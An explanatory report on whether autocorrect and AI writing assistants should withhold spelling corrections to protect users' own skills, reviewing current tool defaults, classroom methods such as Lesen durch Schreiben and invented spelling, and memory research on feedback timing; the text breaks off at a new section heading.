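# Does withholding correction in AI writing tools protect users' own spelling and writing skills?

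## What do autocorrect and AI writing assistants do with a writer's errors?

Autocorrect replaces misspelled words as the writer types. A spell checker underlines possible misspellings and offers alternatives. An AI writing assistant, such as Grammarly or a chatbot, can also correct grammar and rewrite whole sentences. Most of these tools supply the correction immediately or after one click. Some spelling teachers instead let pupils work out a spelling before they see the answer. Whether software should do the same depends on how automatic correction affects people's own spelling and writing, and on whether withholding it would change that effect.

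### Five ways to treat one misspelling

Suppose a writer types "The hall can accomodate ninety guests." To correct "accomodate," which is missing an m, the writer or the software has to detect the error, choose the right spelling and type it. *Tools That Teach Too*, Fleming's (2019) doctoral dissertation on spelling software, compares autocorrect and spell checking by how much of the work each leaves to the user. Tools that withhold more of the correction can be compared in the same way.

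| Treatment | Who detects the error | Who chooses the right form | Who types it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Visible correction | Tool | Tool proposes, writer accepts | Usually the tool, after a click |
| Flag only | Tool | Writer | Writer |
| Delayed correction | Writer or tool, depending on the design | Writer tries first, tool answers later | Writer, at least on the first try |
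| Full withholding | Writer, or nobody | Writer | Writer |

In silent correction, the tool replaces the error automatically, without asking or telling the writer. Ordinary autocorrect is the main example. It inserts the missing m when the writer presses the space bar, and a writer who is looking at the keys or thinking about the guests may never learn that it was missing. *Can a 'pedagogical' spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?* (Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, 2021), a study of adults learning Spanish, describes Microsoft Word's autocorrect as instantaneous and without notification.

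Visible correction means that the tool marks the error and shows the right form, with or without an explanation. Usually the writer clicks on a red underline and picks "accommodate" from a menu, and the software inserts the word, so the writer approves the spelling without typing it. Fleming built two spell checkers that showed the right form in a menu but left the typing to the user. One kept the misspelling on the screen for the user to repair, and the other removed it, so the user had to type the whole word again. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore tested a spell checker for learners of Spanish that also explains errors. A learner who types "differente" sees the correct "diferente", a note that no Spanish word contains a double f, and three other words that follow the same pattern.

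A flag-only tool marks "accomodate" as misspelled but doesn't offer a correction, so the writer has to work out which letters are wrong. Researchers on language teaching call this indirect feedback, as opposed to direct feedback, where the teacher supplies the correction. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore set out the argument for indirect feedback, which is that learners who search their own knowledge process the word more deeply and may remember it better. The argument against it is that learners may get stuck or replace one error with another, for example by changing "accomodate" to "acomodate", which is further from the correct spelling.

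Delayed correction gives the writer the right form, but only after an attempt or a set time. A program might withhold the correct spelling of "accommodate" until the writer has tried twice or finished the document. A teacher who hands back a marked essay is also delaying correction until the writing is finished.

A tool that fully withholds correction neither marks the error nor gives the right form. One group in the Spanish study wrote in Microsoft Notepad, a plain text editor that had no spell checker at the time. A writer who thinks the word has one m gets no sign of the error from such a program, so it stays until a reader finds it.

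### How the software finds the right form

The oldest method is to look up each typed word in a dictionary. If the word is missing, the software treats it as an error and searches for entries that differ from it by only a letter or two. "Accomodate" is easy to correct because it is one letter short of "accommodate" and close to very few other words. Microsoft's *AutoCorrect options* describes two parts of Word's AutoCorrect. One is a table that pairs common mistakes with their replacements, to which users can add their own pairs, such as "usualy" and "usually". The other is an option that substitutes the best match from the spell checker's main dictionary. Simple look-up misses an error that is itself a word, such as "form" typed for "from".

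Predictive keyboards estimate which word the writer is likely to want from the words so far and the writer's habits. On the iPhone, according to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone*, the suggestions draw on past conversations, writing style and websites visited in Safari. The keyboard can suggest a word before the writer makes an error. If it offers "accommodate" after "acco" and the writer taps it, the writer has not misspelled anything, but also has not had to remember how many m's the word has. This kind of prediction falls slightly outside the scale of correction, but it removes the same bit of practice.

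A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate likely text. When a writer asks it to improve a passage, it produces a new version of the whole passage. Given "The hall can accomodate ninety people," it might correct the spelling of "accommodate," or it might return "The hall seats ninety." The second version removes the misspelled word, so the writer doesn't learn that it was misspelled or how to spell it.

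### What the tools do by default in late 2026

Phones correct the most freely, partly because people mistype more on small screens. Auto-Correction is on by default on the iPhone. Since iOS 17, the 2023 version of the iPhone's operating system, the keyboard has temporarily underlined each word it changes, and the writer can tap the underline to pick something else. iOS 27 reached iPhones in mid-September 2026 (Christoffel, *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features you’ll use all the time*, 2026). It includes an automatic proofreader that displays spelling and grammar suggestions across the whole system as people type (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27*, 2026).

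Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, also corrects by default. In October 2025 it began to highlight the words it had changed, and tapping the highlight brings up the original word, according to Android Authority's *Google is making it easier to fix Gboard’s most annoying auto-correct errors* (2025). Gboard has a proofreading button too. When it finds errors in a message, a "Fix it" label appears, and one tap applies the corrections, according to Google's *About proofread with Gboard*. A writer who uses this button has asked for help but may not have looked at each error.

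The new underlines and highlights make phone autocorrect only partly less silent. They are meant to help people catch replacements that the software got wrong. The mark shows that a word was changed, but the writer has to tap it to see more. Somebody who typed "accomodate" and now sees "accommodate" with a faint line under it has little reason to tap, since the word looks fine. It still makes sense to count these keyboards as silent correction, though they are less silent than older versions.

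Google Docs similarly corrects some errors and flags others. Google (2020) added autocorrect to Docs in February 2020 and turned it on by default. A grey dashed underline appears beneath each corrected word and disappears as the writer keeps typing. The launch excluded school accounts, but Google (2020) extended autocorrect to them in June, again on by default, although users could switch it off. Docs puts a red line under suspected misspellings that autocorrect leaves alone, and clicking on the word brings up a suggestion. When the software has no suggestion, Docs only flags the word, though not by design. Google says the writer can then change the word unaided, ignore the line or add the word to a personal dictionary.

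Microsoft Word corrects some misspellings without asking and marks others with a red underline. According to Microsoft, the standard installation of Office matches misspellings against the main dictionary and corrects them, and a button appears when the writer hovers over a changed word. Users can turn off the underlines in the desktop program but not in Word for the web, Microsoft notes. Word's Editor also suggests shorter sentences, simpler words or a more formal tone, and the writer accepts or ignores each suggestion, according to Microsoft's *Check grammar, spelling, and more in Word*.

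Grammarly, now part of a suite of products named Superhuman, mostly changes text only when the writer approves. It underlines a doubtful passage, and the writer hovers over it to accept or dismiss the suggestion, according to Grammarly's *Superhuman Go browser extension user guide*. (Its iPhone keyboard has an autocorrect that users can switch off.) Superhuman's *Customize the Grammarly agent* covers corrections to single words, full sentences and paragraphs. Barker (2025), in *Grammarly Revisited*, a hands-on review for Carleton College in Minnesota, found that most of the newer AI features propose revisions paragraph by paragraph for the writer to approve or discard. Barker complained that many of these features are designed to do the writer's work, although the marketing suggests they only assist. The writer sees the rewritten paragraph before approving it, but one click may accept a dozen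 changes, and a corrected spelling of "accommodate" is easy to miss among them.

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude change a draft only when asked, and how they treat errors depends on the request. Superhuman similarly describes its own chat agent, Go, as a tool that users prompt to generate a draft or refine existing text. An assistant asked to "fix my spelling" may well return a clean paragraph with no list of changes, which amounts to silent correction unless the writer compares the two versions. But a writer can also ask it to mark the misspelled words without correcting them. This makes chat assistants the most flexible of these tools, though few people are likely to ask for less help than they can get.

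None of these products withholds a correction by default when it has one. Writers can turn features off, but the usual settings remove all help. For example, clearing the spell-check box in desktop Word stops it from flagging errors as well as suggesting corrections. The closest alternative to a mode that has writers try first is the ordinary red underline, but this requires the discipline to try the word again before opening the menu.

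### Slips and knowledge errors

A writer who knows how to spell "accommodate" may still type "accomodate" by pressing the m key once instead of twice. Such an error, in a word the writer can spell, is a slip. If the writer believes that the word has one m, the same misspelling is a knowledge error, which comes from not knowing the right form. The linguist Pit Corder drew much the same distinction in 1967 between what he termed performance errors and competence errors.

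How common slips and knowledge errors are depends on who is writing. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore note that when proficient writers misspell words in their native language, the mistakes are often just slips of the keyboard. But Anne Rimrott and Trude Heift analysed texts by learners of German in 2005 and found that 80% of the misspellings were knowledge errors. Word's spell checker successfully handled only 52% of all the errors, and it did much worse on knowledge errors, where the learners most needed help, than on slips.

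A person who made a slip has nothing to learn from it, so silent correction just saves them time. But someone who made a knowledge error and never sees the repair goes on thinking the word has one m. This is why Blázquez-Carretero and Woore worry about autocorrect. They draw on a theory that people learn a language partly by noticing the gap between what they produced and the correct form, and that gap is hard to notice when the correction is automatic.

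The software receives the same ten letters in both cases. It could guess which case applies from the writer's history, for instance by checking whether they have spelled the word correctly before. Without such evidence, a tool that withheld every correction would make good spellers retype words they already know.

### Recognising a spelling and producing it

Most people can recognise the correct spelling of some words that they cannot reliably write, because recognising a spelling requires less memory than producing it. A vague memory of "accommodate" may be enough to recognise it on the screen, but writing it requires recalling every letter in order.

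A writer who is unsure of both doublings in "accommodate" has four possible spellings, with one or two c's and one or two m's, so a blind guess is right one time in four. A spell checker's menu may show only the correct spelling. The writer can then pick it because it looks vaguely familiar, or trust the software without knowing the word at all. Clicking the correct spelling is therefore weak evidence that the writer could have produced it. Researchers sometimes measure the skills separately for this reason. In a 2017 experiment with Taiwanese students of English, Lin and colleagues scored the detection of misspellings separately from their correction, and the two did not always improve together.

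### Skill, atrophy and overreliance

A document written with autocorrect on shows how well the person and the software spell together, but it is poor evidence of what the person can do alone. Fleming takes up an older distinction between effects *with* a technology, meaning what people can do while they use it, and effects *of* a technology, meaning what remains afterwards. Finding out whether a tool has improved or weakened people's own spelling requires testing them afterwards without it. In the Spanish study, for instance, participants practised with or without a spell checker and then typed out 17 spoken sentences in Notepad.

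A person may score low on an unaided test because they have lost a skill or because they never learned it. Skill atrophy is the loss of a skill through disuse. An adult who could spell "accommodate" at twenty but cannot at forty, after two decades of autocorrect, might be an example. A child whose phone has always corrected the word may never have learned to spell it. Both would misspell it on the test, and only an earlier measurement can tell the two cases apart. The popular comparison with satellite navigation tends to blur this distinction. Fleming cites research in which people who navigated by GPS ended up knowing less about the route they had taken. Those people had failed to learn the route rather than forgotten it.

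Overreliance on a writing tool means accepting its output when it is wrong, or being unable to write without it. A writer who types "definately" and sends the message after autocorrect changes the word to "defiantly" has overrelied in the first sense. Someone who gets stuck on a handwritten form because nothing underlines misspellings has overrelied in the second. The second sense overlaps with weak spelling, but the first need not, since an excellent speller in a hurry can also miss "defiantly".

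Whether withholding corrections preserves skill is a separate question from whether it makes people less dependent on the tool. Answering the first takes an unaided test, and ideally a measurement from before people started using the tool. Answering the second requires checking whether they reject bad suggestions and can manage with the software off. The answers could differ. After a month of practice with a tool that flags errors without correcting them, a person might spell better but still accept whatever their phone suggests. A poor speller might learn nothing new about double letters but start checking every replacement.

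## Does inquiry-based spelling teaching withhold correction, and does it work?

People who want writing tools to let users try first often point to classroom teaching, and they may mean any of three practices. In structured word inquiry, pupils investigate why a word is spelled the way it is. In invented spelling, young children write words as they hear them, and in the guided version an adult then responds to the attempt. "Lesen durch Schreiben" (reading through writing), a method from German-speaking primary schools, also has children write by ear, but teachers do not correct errors for a long time.

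| Practice | What the teacher holds back | For how long | What the pupil gets instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured word inquiry | The reason for a spelling, seldom the spelling itself | Part of a lesson | Related words, the word's history, leading questions |
| Guided invented spelling | The full correct spelling | Until the child has tried, or until the attempts are nearly right | A spelling slightly better than the child's own |
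| Lesen durch Schreiben | Any sign of the error, and the correct spelling | A long time | A chart that matches sounds to letters |

Only Lesen durch Schreiben comes close to full withholding, and its spelling results are the least encouraging of the three.

### Structured word inquiry

In structured word inquiry, if a pupil writes "sine" for "sign", the teacher asks the class why the word has a g instead of just supplying the letter. Slides from the Nuffield Foundation (2018), a British charity that funded a trial of the method, list "sign" with "signature" and "signal" and give their Latin root, *signare*, "to mark with a stamp or sign". Pupils can hear the g in "signal" and see that all three words relate to marks. They split words into parts, such as "sign + al" and "de + sign", and may look up a word's history in an online dictionary. Knowing the reason for the silent g may also help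 them spell words they haven't studied, such as "assign".

*Examining the effects of Structured Word Inquiry* (Georgiou, Savage and colleagues, 2021) gives other questions that pupils investigate, such as why "two" has a w and "too" does not, or why the sh sound in "action" is spelled with a t. Each question reveals the correct spelling, so the teacher withholds only the explanation and guides the class towards it. The closest equivalent in software is visible correction with an explanation, except that the pupils have to find the explanation themselves. The spell checker for learners of Spanish listed similar words that could have supported such an inquiry, but it did not prompt learners to carry one out.

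Advocates start from the fact that English spelling records meaning as well as sound. The silent g in "sign", for example, shows that the word is related to "signal". Pupils taught only phonics, or which letters stand for which sounds, have to memorise the g as an oddity. Research on teaching morphology, the meaningful parts of words, gives this argument some support. Bowers, Kirby and Deacon (2010) reviewed 22 studies in *The effects of morphological instruction on literacy skills* and found that such teaching helped learners, especially weaker readers. But Georgiou and colleagues point out that only four of those studies explicitly taught pupils that a base keeps its spelling when its pronunciation changes, as in "sign" and "signal".

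Few trials have tested structured word inquiry itself, and not all of them measured spelling. In 2010 Bowers and Kirby randomly assigned 81 pupils in grades 4 and 5 to twenty 50-minute sessions of word inquiry or to their usual lessons. Afterwards, the word-inquiry group was better at defining both the words it had studied and new words built on the same bases. It had no advantage on new words that shared only a prefix or suffix with the taught ones. This is good evidence of transfer in vocabulary, not spelling.

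In 2013 Devonshire and colleagues did find better spelling, as well as better reading, among five- to seven-year-olds who had lessons in the style of word inquiry than among children who had phonics. Critics objected to the comparison. Castles, Rastle and Nation noted that the phonics group also learned whole words by rote at home and had encouragement to guess words from context and pictures, both of which may have weakened the phonics teaching. Supporters of phonics can also cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Galuschka and colleagues, which pooled 22 randomised trials of reading programmes. Phonics was the only method with a significant effect on spelling, with an effect size of 0.34. (An effect size is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, so 0.34 is about a third of a standard deviation.)

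The largest trial of word inquiry, the MORPH project, randomly assigned 270 poor readers and spellers in and around Bristol, aged about eight and ten, to word inquiry or to Motivated Reading, which taught vocabulary and reading strategies but nothing about word structure. Both groups were scheduled for three 20-minute lessons a week for 24 weeks. Georgiou and colleagues report that spelling improved under both programmes, with no significant difference overall, and that the children who began as the weakest readers gained more in reading from Motivated Reading. Word inquiry's only advantage was that its younger pupils spelled untaught words somewhat better than the younger pupils in Motivated Reading, but its older pupils showed no such advantage.

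Teaching assistants gave the lessons in Bristol, and many of them were new to the ideas. On a scale from one to four, they rated the difficulty of word inquiry at 3.1 and of Motivated Reading at 1.8. The trial therefore seems to show that word inquiry did no better when guided by people who had only just learned it. A more expert teacher might get better results, but that also means the method depends heavily on someone who knows where the inquiry should end up.

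Georgiou and colleagues ran a smaller, more closely supervised trial. They took 51 Canadian third-graders who still read poorly after earlier help, and randomly assigned them to word inquiry, a phonics programme or ordinary lessons. Graduate students taught the children one to one for about 12 hours over ten weeks, and 48 children finished. Children in both programmes did better than those in ordinary lessons on a reading test about related words. That was the only significant overall advantage, so this trial also did not show a clear benefit for spelling.

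All these experiments compared word inquiry with lessons that had different content. None included a group whose teacher explained at the start that "sign" has a g because of "signal". So even where pupils taught through word inquiry did better, they may have benefited from the explanation rather than from having to look for it.

### Invented spelling with an adult's reply

A five-year-old who knows a few letters might write "lady" as LD, using the name of the letter D for the whole second syllable. The child has listened to the word, divided it into parts and matched them to letters. In unguided invented spelling, the adult accepts LD without correcting it. In the guided form, the adult praises the attempt and shows the child a version with one more correct letter, perhaps LAD, and later a version closer to the correct spelling.

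Much of the research comes from two Canadian psychologists, Gene Ouellette and Monique Sénéchal. Ouellette told Loewus (2017), in *Invented Spelling Leads to Better Reading, Study Says*, that invented spelling is "like the missing piece" in learning to read. The argument is that writing an unknown word requires a child to connect sounds with letters, while copying a word or reciting the alphabet does not.

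Ouellette and Sénéchal tested children in their first year of school and again about a year later (*Invented spelling in kindergarten as a predictor of reading and spelling*). The quality of the children's early invented spellings predicted their later reading, even after allowing for how well they knew the alphabet and could pick out sounds. But this correlation can't establish that inventing spellings helped them learn to read, because children who quickly grasp how writing works may both invent better spellings and read sooner.

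The group's experiments are stronger evidence. In one, kindergarteners spent four weeks either inventing spellings with feedback, training their awareness of speech sounds, or drawing. The children who invented spellings then learned to read more words in a standard learning task than either of the other groups. A second experiment randomly assigned 56 kindergarteners with poor awareness of speech sounds to invented spelling, practice at splitting words into sounds, or storybook reading. All three groups had 16 small-group sessions, learned the same letters and worked with the same 40 words. The invented-spelling children again learned to read the most words, although those who practised splitting words had become just as aware of sounds, so writing the words down seems to have helped beyond improving that awareness.

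A common worry is that children who invent spellings will remember the wrong versions. In a booklet for parents and teachers about research in six schools, Carleton University (2025) reports that the researchers did not find that invented spelling made correct spelling harder to learn in grade 1. Children who reached the final phase saw the correct spelling, so this finding applies to delayed correction, not to children who are never corrected.

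The benefits may also last. Albuquerque and Alves Martins (2019), in *Enhancing Children's Literacy Learning*, randomly assigned 100 Portuguese five-year-olds to ten sessions of invented spelling or of storybook reading and followed them through primary school. The invented-spelling group still had an advantage in reading and writing at the end of grade 3, a surprisingly long-lasting effect for ten sessions. But the other group listened to stories and didn't practice spelling, so the experiment can't show whether the children would have learned less if an adult had given them the right letters at once.

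### Lesen durch Schreiben

The Swiss teacher Jürgen Reichen set out Lesen durch Schreiben ("reading through writing") in 1988. Funke (2014) describes the method in *Erstunterricht nach der Methode "Lesen durch Schreiben" und Ergebnisse schriftsprachlichen Lernens*. A child who wants to write a word says it slowly and splits it into sounds. For each sound, the child finds the matching picture on a chart, such as a wheel (*Rad*) for the r sound, and copies the letter printed beside it. The child can build whole words this way without help and can write about anything from the first weeks of school. Teachers do not teach reading, because Reichen expected it to develop by itself.

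The chart works well for words that are spelled the way they sound. It fails for a word like *Vater* (father), which begins with an f sound. A child who follows the chart correctly will write an F, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake. According to Funke, critics object that German spelling, like English spelling, marks grammar and word structure as well as sound, and that the method leaves children to discover this on their own.

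#### The Bonn study

The best-known evidence against the method comes from the University of Bonn. In *Rechtschreiberfolg nach unterschiedlichen Didaktiken*, Kuhl and Röhr-Sendlmeier (2018) compared three approaches among 3,084 pupils in 12 primary schools in North Rhine-Westphalia. In the first, classes followed a primer (*Fibel*), a textbook course that goes from simple spellings to complex ones, and teachers corrected errors from the beginning. In the second, classes used Lesen durch Schreiben, and teachers left errors uncorrected for a long time. In the third, the *Rechtschreibwerkstatt* (spelling workshop), pupils worked through a set of materials in an order they chose, did a lot of copying and were supposed to correct their own mistakes, with the teacher there to advise.

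The researchers followed 284 children from the start of school to the end of grade 3 and gave them a standardised dictation every six months from the end of grade 1. The primer pupils spelled better every time, mostly by a large margin. The ranking was the same among another 2,800 children tested in different grades. By the end of grade 4, pupils taught with Lesen durch Schreiben made 55% more errors than primer pupils, and those taught with the spelling workshop made 105% more. About 10% of the primer fourth-graders were in the bottom quarter for spelling, compared with 20% and 34% in the other two groups.

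A privileged start can't explain the primer group's lead, because the Lesen durch Schreiben children had started school with better knowledge of letters and sounds and lived in more expensive neighbourhoods. The three groups also reported equal enjoyment of reading and writing. Advocates of late correction had argued that early correction discourages children, but Kuhl and Röhr-Sendlmeier found no sign of that.

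Hans Brügelmann, a long-standing advocate of letting children write freely from the start, criticizes the study on several grounds in *Schreiben, wie man spricht* (2020). He writes that the researchers did not observe lessons or ask teachers what they actually did, so nobody knows how closely the classes followed their official method, especially in the later grades. He also disputes that the groups were comparable. Kuhl and Röhr-Sendlmeier say that they chose the schools at random and confirmed on site that each school used its method. But random selection would not ensure that the groups were comparable, since the schools had chosen their own methods and may have differed in other ways.

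One of Brügelmann's objections is that the Lesen durch Schreiben pupils were average throughout primary school by the dictation's national norms, while the primer classes were unusually good and the workshop classes unusually poor. This weakens any claim that late correction ruined the Lesen durch Schreiben pupils' spelling, but they still spelled worse than the primer pupils, who had started at a lower level.

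The study is even less useful for isolating the effect of correction. Primer teachers corrected early, but they also taught spelling patterns in a planned order and led the lessons. A workshop pupil who had to correct mistakes alone may have struggled because of that task or because nobody had taught them the relevant pattern.

#### The wider evidence and the bans

Funke pooled 16 studies, completed between 1985 and 2010, that compared Lesen durch Schreiben with primers. None was a true experiment. At the end of grade 1, the Lesen durch Schreiben classes were ahead in spelling by an average effect size of 0.28, but the results varied too much for that average to be meaningful. In grades 2 to 4 they were behind by 0.26. Funke suggests that early leads like the one in grade 1 arise because children who write by ear get many letters right before they start worrying about correct forms, and may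 be less likely to leave a word blank.

When Funke kept only the samples that had controlled for the children's starting level, the deficit shrank to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. Advocates often cite this result, and it does undercut the larger figure. But the standard error was 0.15, so the data are consistent with anything from a deficit of nearly 0.4 to a small advantage. Funke warns that the absence of a significant difference doesn't prove the methods are equal. He also found that in two of the studies, teachers who chose Lesen durch Schreiben were less likely to call reliable spelling an important goal, which could lower their pupils' scores regardless of the method.

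The freedom may set weaker pupils back more than others. Funke could calculate this for spelling in only one study, where the deficit was 0.29 among children with reading and spelling difficulties and 0.16 among all pupils. In another study, on reading at the end of grade 1, children with below-average cognitive abilities were behind by 0.95, compared with 0.15 for the whole group.

In May 2014, well before the Bonn results, a parliamentary committee in North Rhine-Westphalia heard experts on a motion from the liberal FDP to suspend Lesen durch Schreiben and related methods (Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, *Ausschussprotokoll APr 16/543*, 2014). National tests then added to the pressure. Fourth-graders' spelling fell between 2011 and 2016 while their reading stayed largely stable, according to the Mercator-Institut's *Faktencheck Lesen und Schreiben in der Grundschule*. Some state ministries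 have since banned the method, Brügelmann notes, though he thinks the Bonn study doesn't justify a ban. Politicians also heard the case for early correction. Primer teachers correct wrong spellings so that they don't stick in children's minds, according to slides on the Bonn study among the papers of the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, another state parliament.

A ban is a blunt response to observational studies with conflicting results, but the advocates' own current position is modest. In *Freies Schreiben von Anfang an?*, Brügelmann and Brinkmann (2025) conclude that free writing does no general harm and gives children independence and a voice in the classroom. They find no evidence that it produces generally better results than courses built around correct spelling. They also quote Gerheid Scheerer-Neumann, who concludes that free writing gives children a quick start with the alphabet, but that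 they learn correct spelling largely through later spelling lessons. They recommend telling children from the outset that a standard spelling exists, even if nobody expects them to use it yet. On this view, withholding correction is tolerable for a while because a teacher will eventually teach the spelling.

### What explicit teaching adds

Steve Graham and Tanya Santangelo's 2014 meta-analysis pooled 53 studies of spelling instruction, with about 6,000 pupils from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. Formal spelling lessons were more effective than no spelling lessons (effect size 0.54) and more effective than informal approaches, in which pupils pick up spelling as they read and write (effect size 0.43).

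Most adults who use a writing tool are in the informal condition, because they write a lot but get no spelling lessons. If writing alone taught pupils to spell as well as lessons do, the second figure should have been close to zero. Turning off the spell checker would give a writer more unaided practice but no lessons. However, the meta-analysis does not show when a teacher should correct an error, because formal lessons differ from informal ones in many other ways, including the choice of words and the amount of practice.

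### Experiments that varied the correction itself

To show that withholding correction itself helps, a researcher would have to keep the words and the teaching the same and change only whether, or when, children see the correct spelling. Laurence Rieben and colleagues came close in a six-month experiment with five-year-olds who could not yet read, published in 2005 and summarised in *Copie de mots, connaissance des lettres et conscience phonémique* (Martinet and Rieben, 2006).

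One group heard each word, saw a picture of it and wrote it as best they could. A second group did the same, but the experimenter then gave them the correct spelling. A third group copied the words from a model, and the control group drew pictures. In the software terms used for "accomodate", correction was fully withheld from the first group and delayed by moments for the second. The third group saw the answer before writing.

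Children who tried to spell a word and then saw the correct spelling did better on language tests at the end of the year than the control group, who drew. Children who invented spellings without seeing the correct ones did no better than the control group, and neither did those who copied words. To check whether careless copying explained the copying group's result, Martinet and Rieben examined 6,048 of the copied words. The copies were mostly good, and the kinds of errors had almost no connection with the test scores.

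This is the clearest evidence here on withholding, and it counts against full withholding. Attempting a spelling seems to have helped only when the children then saw the correct one. The result also gives some support to delayed correction, since seeing the correct spelling without trying first did not help either. But the summary does not report whether the group that beat the control group also beat the other groups directly. The children were also learning what letters are for, which is a different task from remembering how many m's are in "accommodate".

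Feedback may not need to give children the complete correct spelling. *Invented spelling* (2017) describes an experiment with 132 French-speaking six-year-olds. Three groups invented spellings and then discussed how theirs compared with another version. The first group saw the conventional spelling, the second saw a spelling only slightly more advanced than the child's own, and the third saw a series of improving spellings that ended with the conventional one. A fourth group trained with speech sounds. All four groups made broadly similar progress, though the children who saw the slightly more advanced spelling improved most in spelling and in sounding out words.

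In that experiment, holding back the full answer did no harm, and may have helped a little, when an adult offered a hint suited to what the child had just written. Every group that invented spellings got some reply of this kind. A spell checker that only flags errors doesn't give such hints.

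## What does research on desirable difficulties say about effort, errors and delayed feedback?

In Rieben's experiment, attempting a spelling seems to have helped five-year-olds only when they then saw the correct spelling. Memory researchers have run many experiments with the same structure, mostly on university students and mostly with facts or foreign words. Much of this work concerns desirable difficulties, a term the psychologist Robert Bjork coined in 1994 for conditions that make practice harder and performance worse at the time but improve later retention or transfer. He developed the theory behind it with the psychologist Elizabeth Bjork.

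### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, distinguish two kinds of memory strength. Storage strength is how well someone has learned a thing, which depends on how closely it connects with other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can recall it now, which depends on how recently they met it and what cues are present. Someone who looked up "accommodate" a minute ago has high retrieval strength for it and will type it correctly. But if they have never done anything else with the word, its storage strength is low, and they may well misspell it next month.

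Performance depends only on retrieval strength, so success during practice can be a bad guide to learning. In an experiment that the Bjorks describe, students learned formulas for the volumes of different solids, either one type at a time or mixed together. A week later, those who had mixed practice solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for the others. In another, people who had practised keystroke patterns one at a time greatly overestimated how well they would do the next day. A writer whose phone corrects their spelling all day could similarly overestimate how well they spell.

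The two strengths also affect each other, as Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, explain. The higher the storage strength, the more retrieval strength a person gains from studying or recalling something again. But the higher the retrieval strength, the less storage strength they gain. In other words, people learn little from practising what they can already recall effortlessly, and a certain amount of forgetting makes the next practice more valuable. Researchers are still examining this second claim. Williams College's list of Nate Kornell's publications includes a 2025 paper by Kornell, a frequent collaborator of Robert Bjork, titled *Does memory accessibility affect how much we learn from studying?*

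The theory gives a clear argument against instant correction. A menu that shows "accommodate" makes the spelling as accessible as it can be, so clicking on it should add very little storage strength. A writer who recalls the second m from memory should gain more.

The Bjorks hold that disuse makes memories inaccessible without erasing them, and that high storage strength speeds up relearning. An adult who could spell "accommodate" at twenty but not at forty would then still have most of what they learned, and should need only a few reminders to spell it again. Someone who never learned the word would need much longer. If that is right, the spellings people lose to autocorrect are easy to relearn, and the more serious worry is the spellings they never learn.

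The Bjorks stress that many difficulties are undesirable, and that a difficulty helps only if the learner has the background knowledge or skill to overcome it. A writer who remembers that "accommodate" has some double letters can try out the possibilities, but someone who has only heard the word "sphygmomanometer" will not work out its spelling, however long the software withholds the correction. In the 2020 paper, the Bjorks add that a failed attempt may still help if it activates relevant knowledge, which can make later study more effective. In the experiments behind this claim, people were shown the answer after they failed.

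### Wrong answers, with and without the right one

Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, tested whether a failed attempt to answer a question helps or hurts learning. To make sure that people failed, they mixed real trivia questions with invented ones, such as which peace treaty ended the Calumet War. Participants guessed and then saw the invented answer, the Harris Treaty. They later recalled more of these answers than people who had the same time to study the question and answer but had not guessed. In a second experiment, those who guessed did as well as people who had more than twice as long to study.

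Four more experiments used loosely related word pairs, such as "frog" and "pond". Participants saw the first word and guessed the second, then saw the correct pair. About 97% of their guesses were wrong, such as "toad" for "frog". On the final test, they still remembered these pairs better than pairs they had only read, even though they had spent longer reading the read-only pairs. The advantage was still there a day later. One explanation is that searching for an answer activates related knowledge, and people can then connect the correct answer to it.

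Participants in those experiments saw the answer after every guess. In *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005) compared learning with and without the answer. They taught 258 people 20 words of Luganda, a Ugandan language, such as *leero* ("today"). The participants saw the list twice, and most then took two tests on it. After each response, one group saw the correct translation for five seconds, and another saw only the word "correct" or "incorrect" for the same time. Two groups got no feedback, and one of these had a five-second pause instead. Everyone took a final test a week later.

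For words that people had initially got wrong, seeing the right answer raised recall a week later by 494% compared with no feedback. People told only that a response was incorrect did slightly worse on the second test than on the first, and a week later they did not do significantly better than the groups that got no feedback. The pause, which gave people extra time to think, made no difference either. Feedback after a correct response made little difference. Pashler and colleagues therefore recommend that teaching software respond to errors and move on after correct answers, which is roughly what a spell checker already does.

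The "incorrect" message is the nearest equivalent in these experiments to a flag-only spell checker, but it somewhat understates how much a flag can help. Nobody can work out what *leero* means from being told that their guess was wrong, whereas a writer who sees a red line under "accomodate" already has ten of the eleven letters in the right order and only a few plausible changes to try. The scoring program in the Luganda experiment accepted any answer with at least 70% of its letters correct, so it would have marked "accomodate" as correct. The result applies better to words that the writer has no idea how to spell.

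*The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning* (Butler, Karpicke and Roediger, 2007) gives more detail on what happens to uncorrected errors. Students read 12 short passages and answered six-option multiple-choice questions. They saw the right answer immediately for some questions, later for others, and never for the rest. They then took a final test in which they had to type the answers from memory. In the first experiment, the feedback delay was ten minutes and the final test came the next day. In the second, the delay was one day and the final test came a week after the first session.

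| Treatment of the question | Correct after a day | Correct after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Test, answer shown after a delay | 73% | 70% |
| Test, answer shown immediately | 68% | 60% |
| Test, answer never shown | 51% | 42% |
| No test, passage read only | 31% | 26% |

Even with no feedback, students remembered much more after a test than after reading the passage. This gives some support to full withholding, since a writer who recalls a spelling correctly without help gets useful practice. But students also learned wrong answers from the unmarked test. A week later, they gave one of the incorrect options 26% of the time for questions they had answered without feedback, compared with 18% for questions that had not been on the test and 13% for those they had answered with feedback. In the first experiment, students later corrected about half of their errors when they had seen the answers,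 compared with 11% when they had received no feedback.

One of the comparisons bears directly on spell checker design. Students saw the right answer after a single attempt on some questions, and had to keep choosing until they got it right on others. Scores a week later were practically identical (64% and 65%), although the second procedure demands more effort and many teachers have assumed that it works better. Picking from a list is easier than producing a spelling, so the result may not fully apply to spell checkers. Still, it does not support making a writer try "accommodate" three times before the software shows the correct spelling.

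### Why reduced feedback helps with movements

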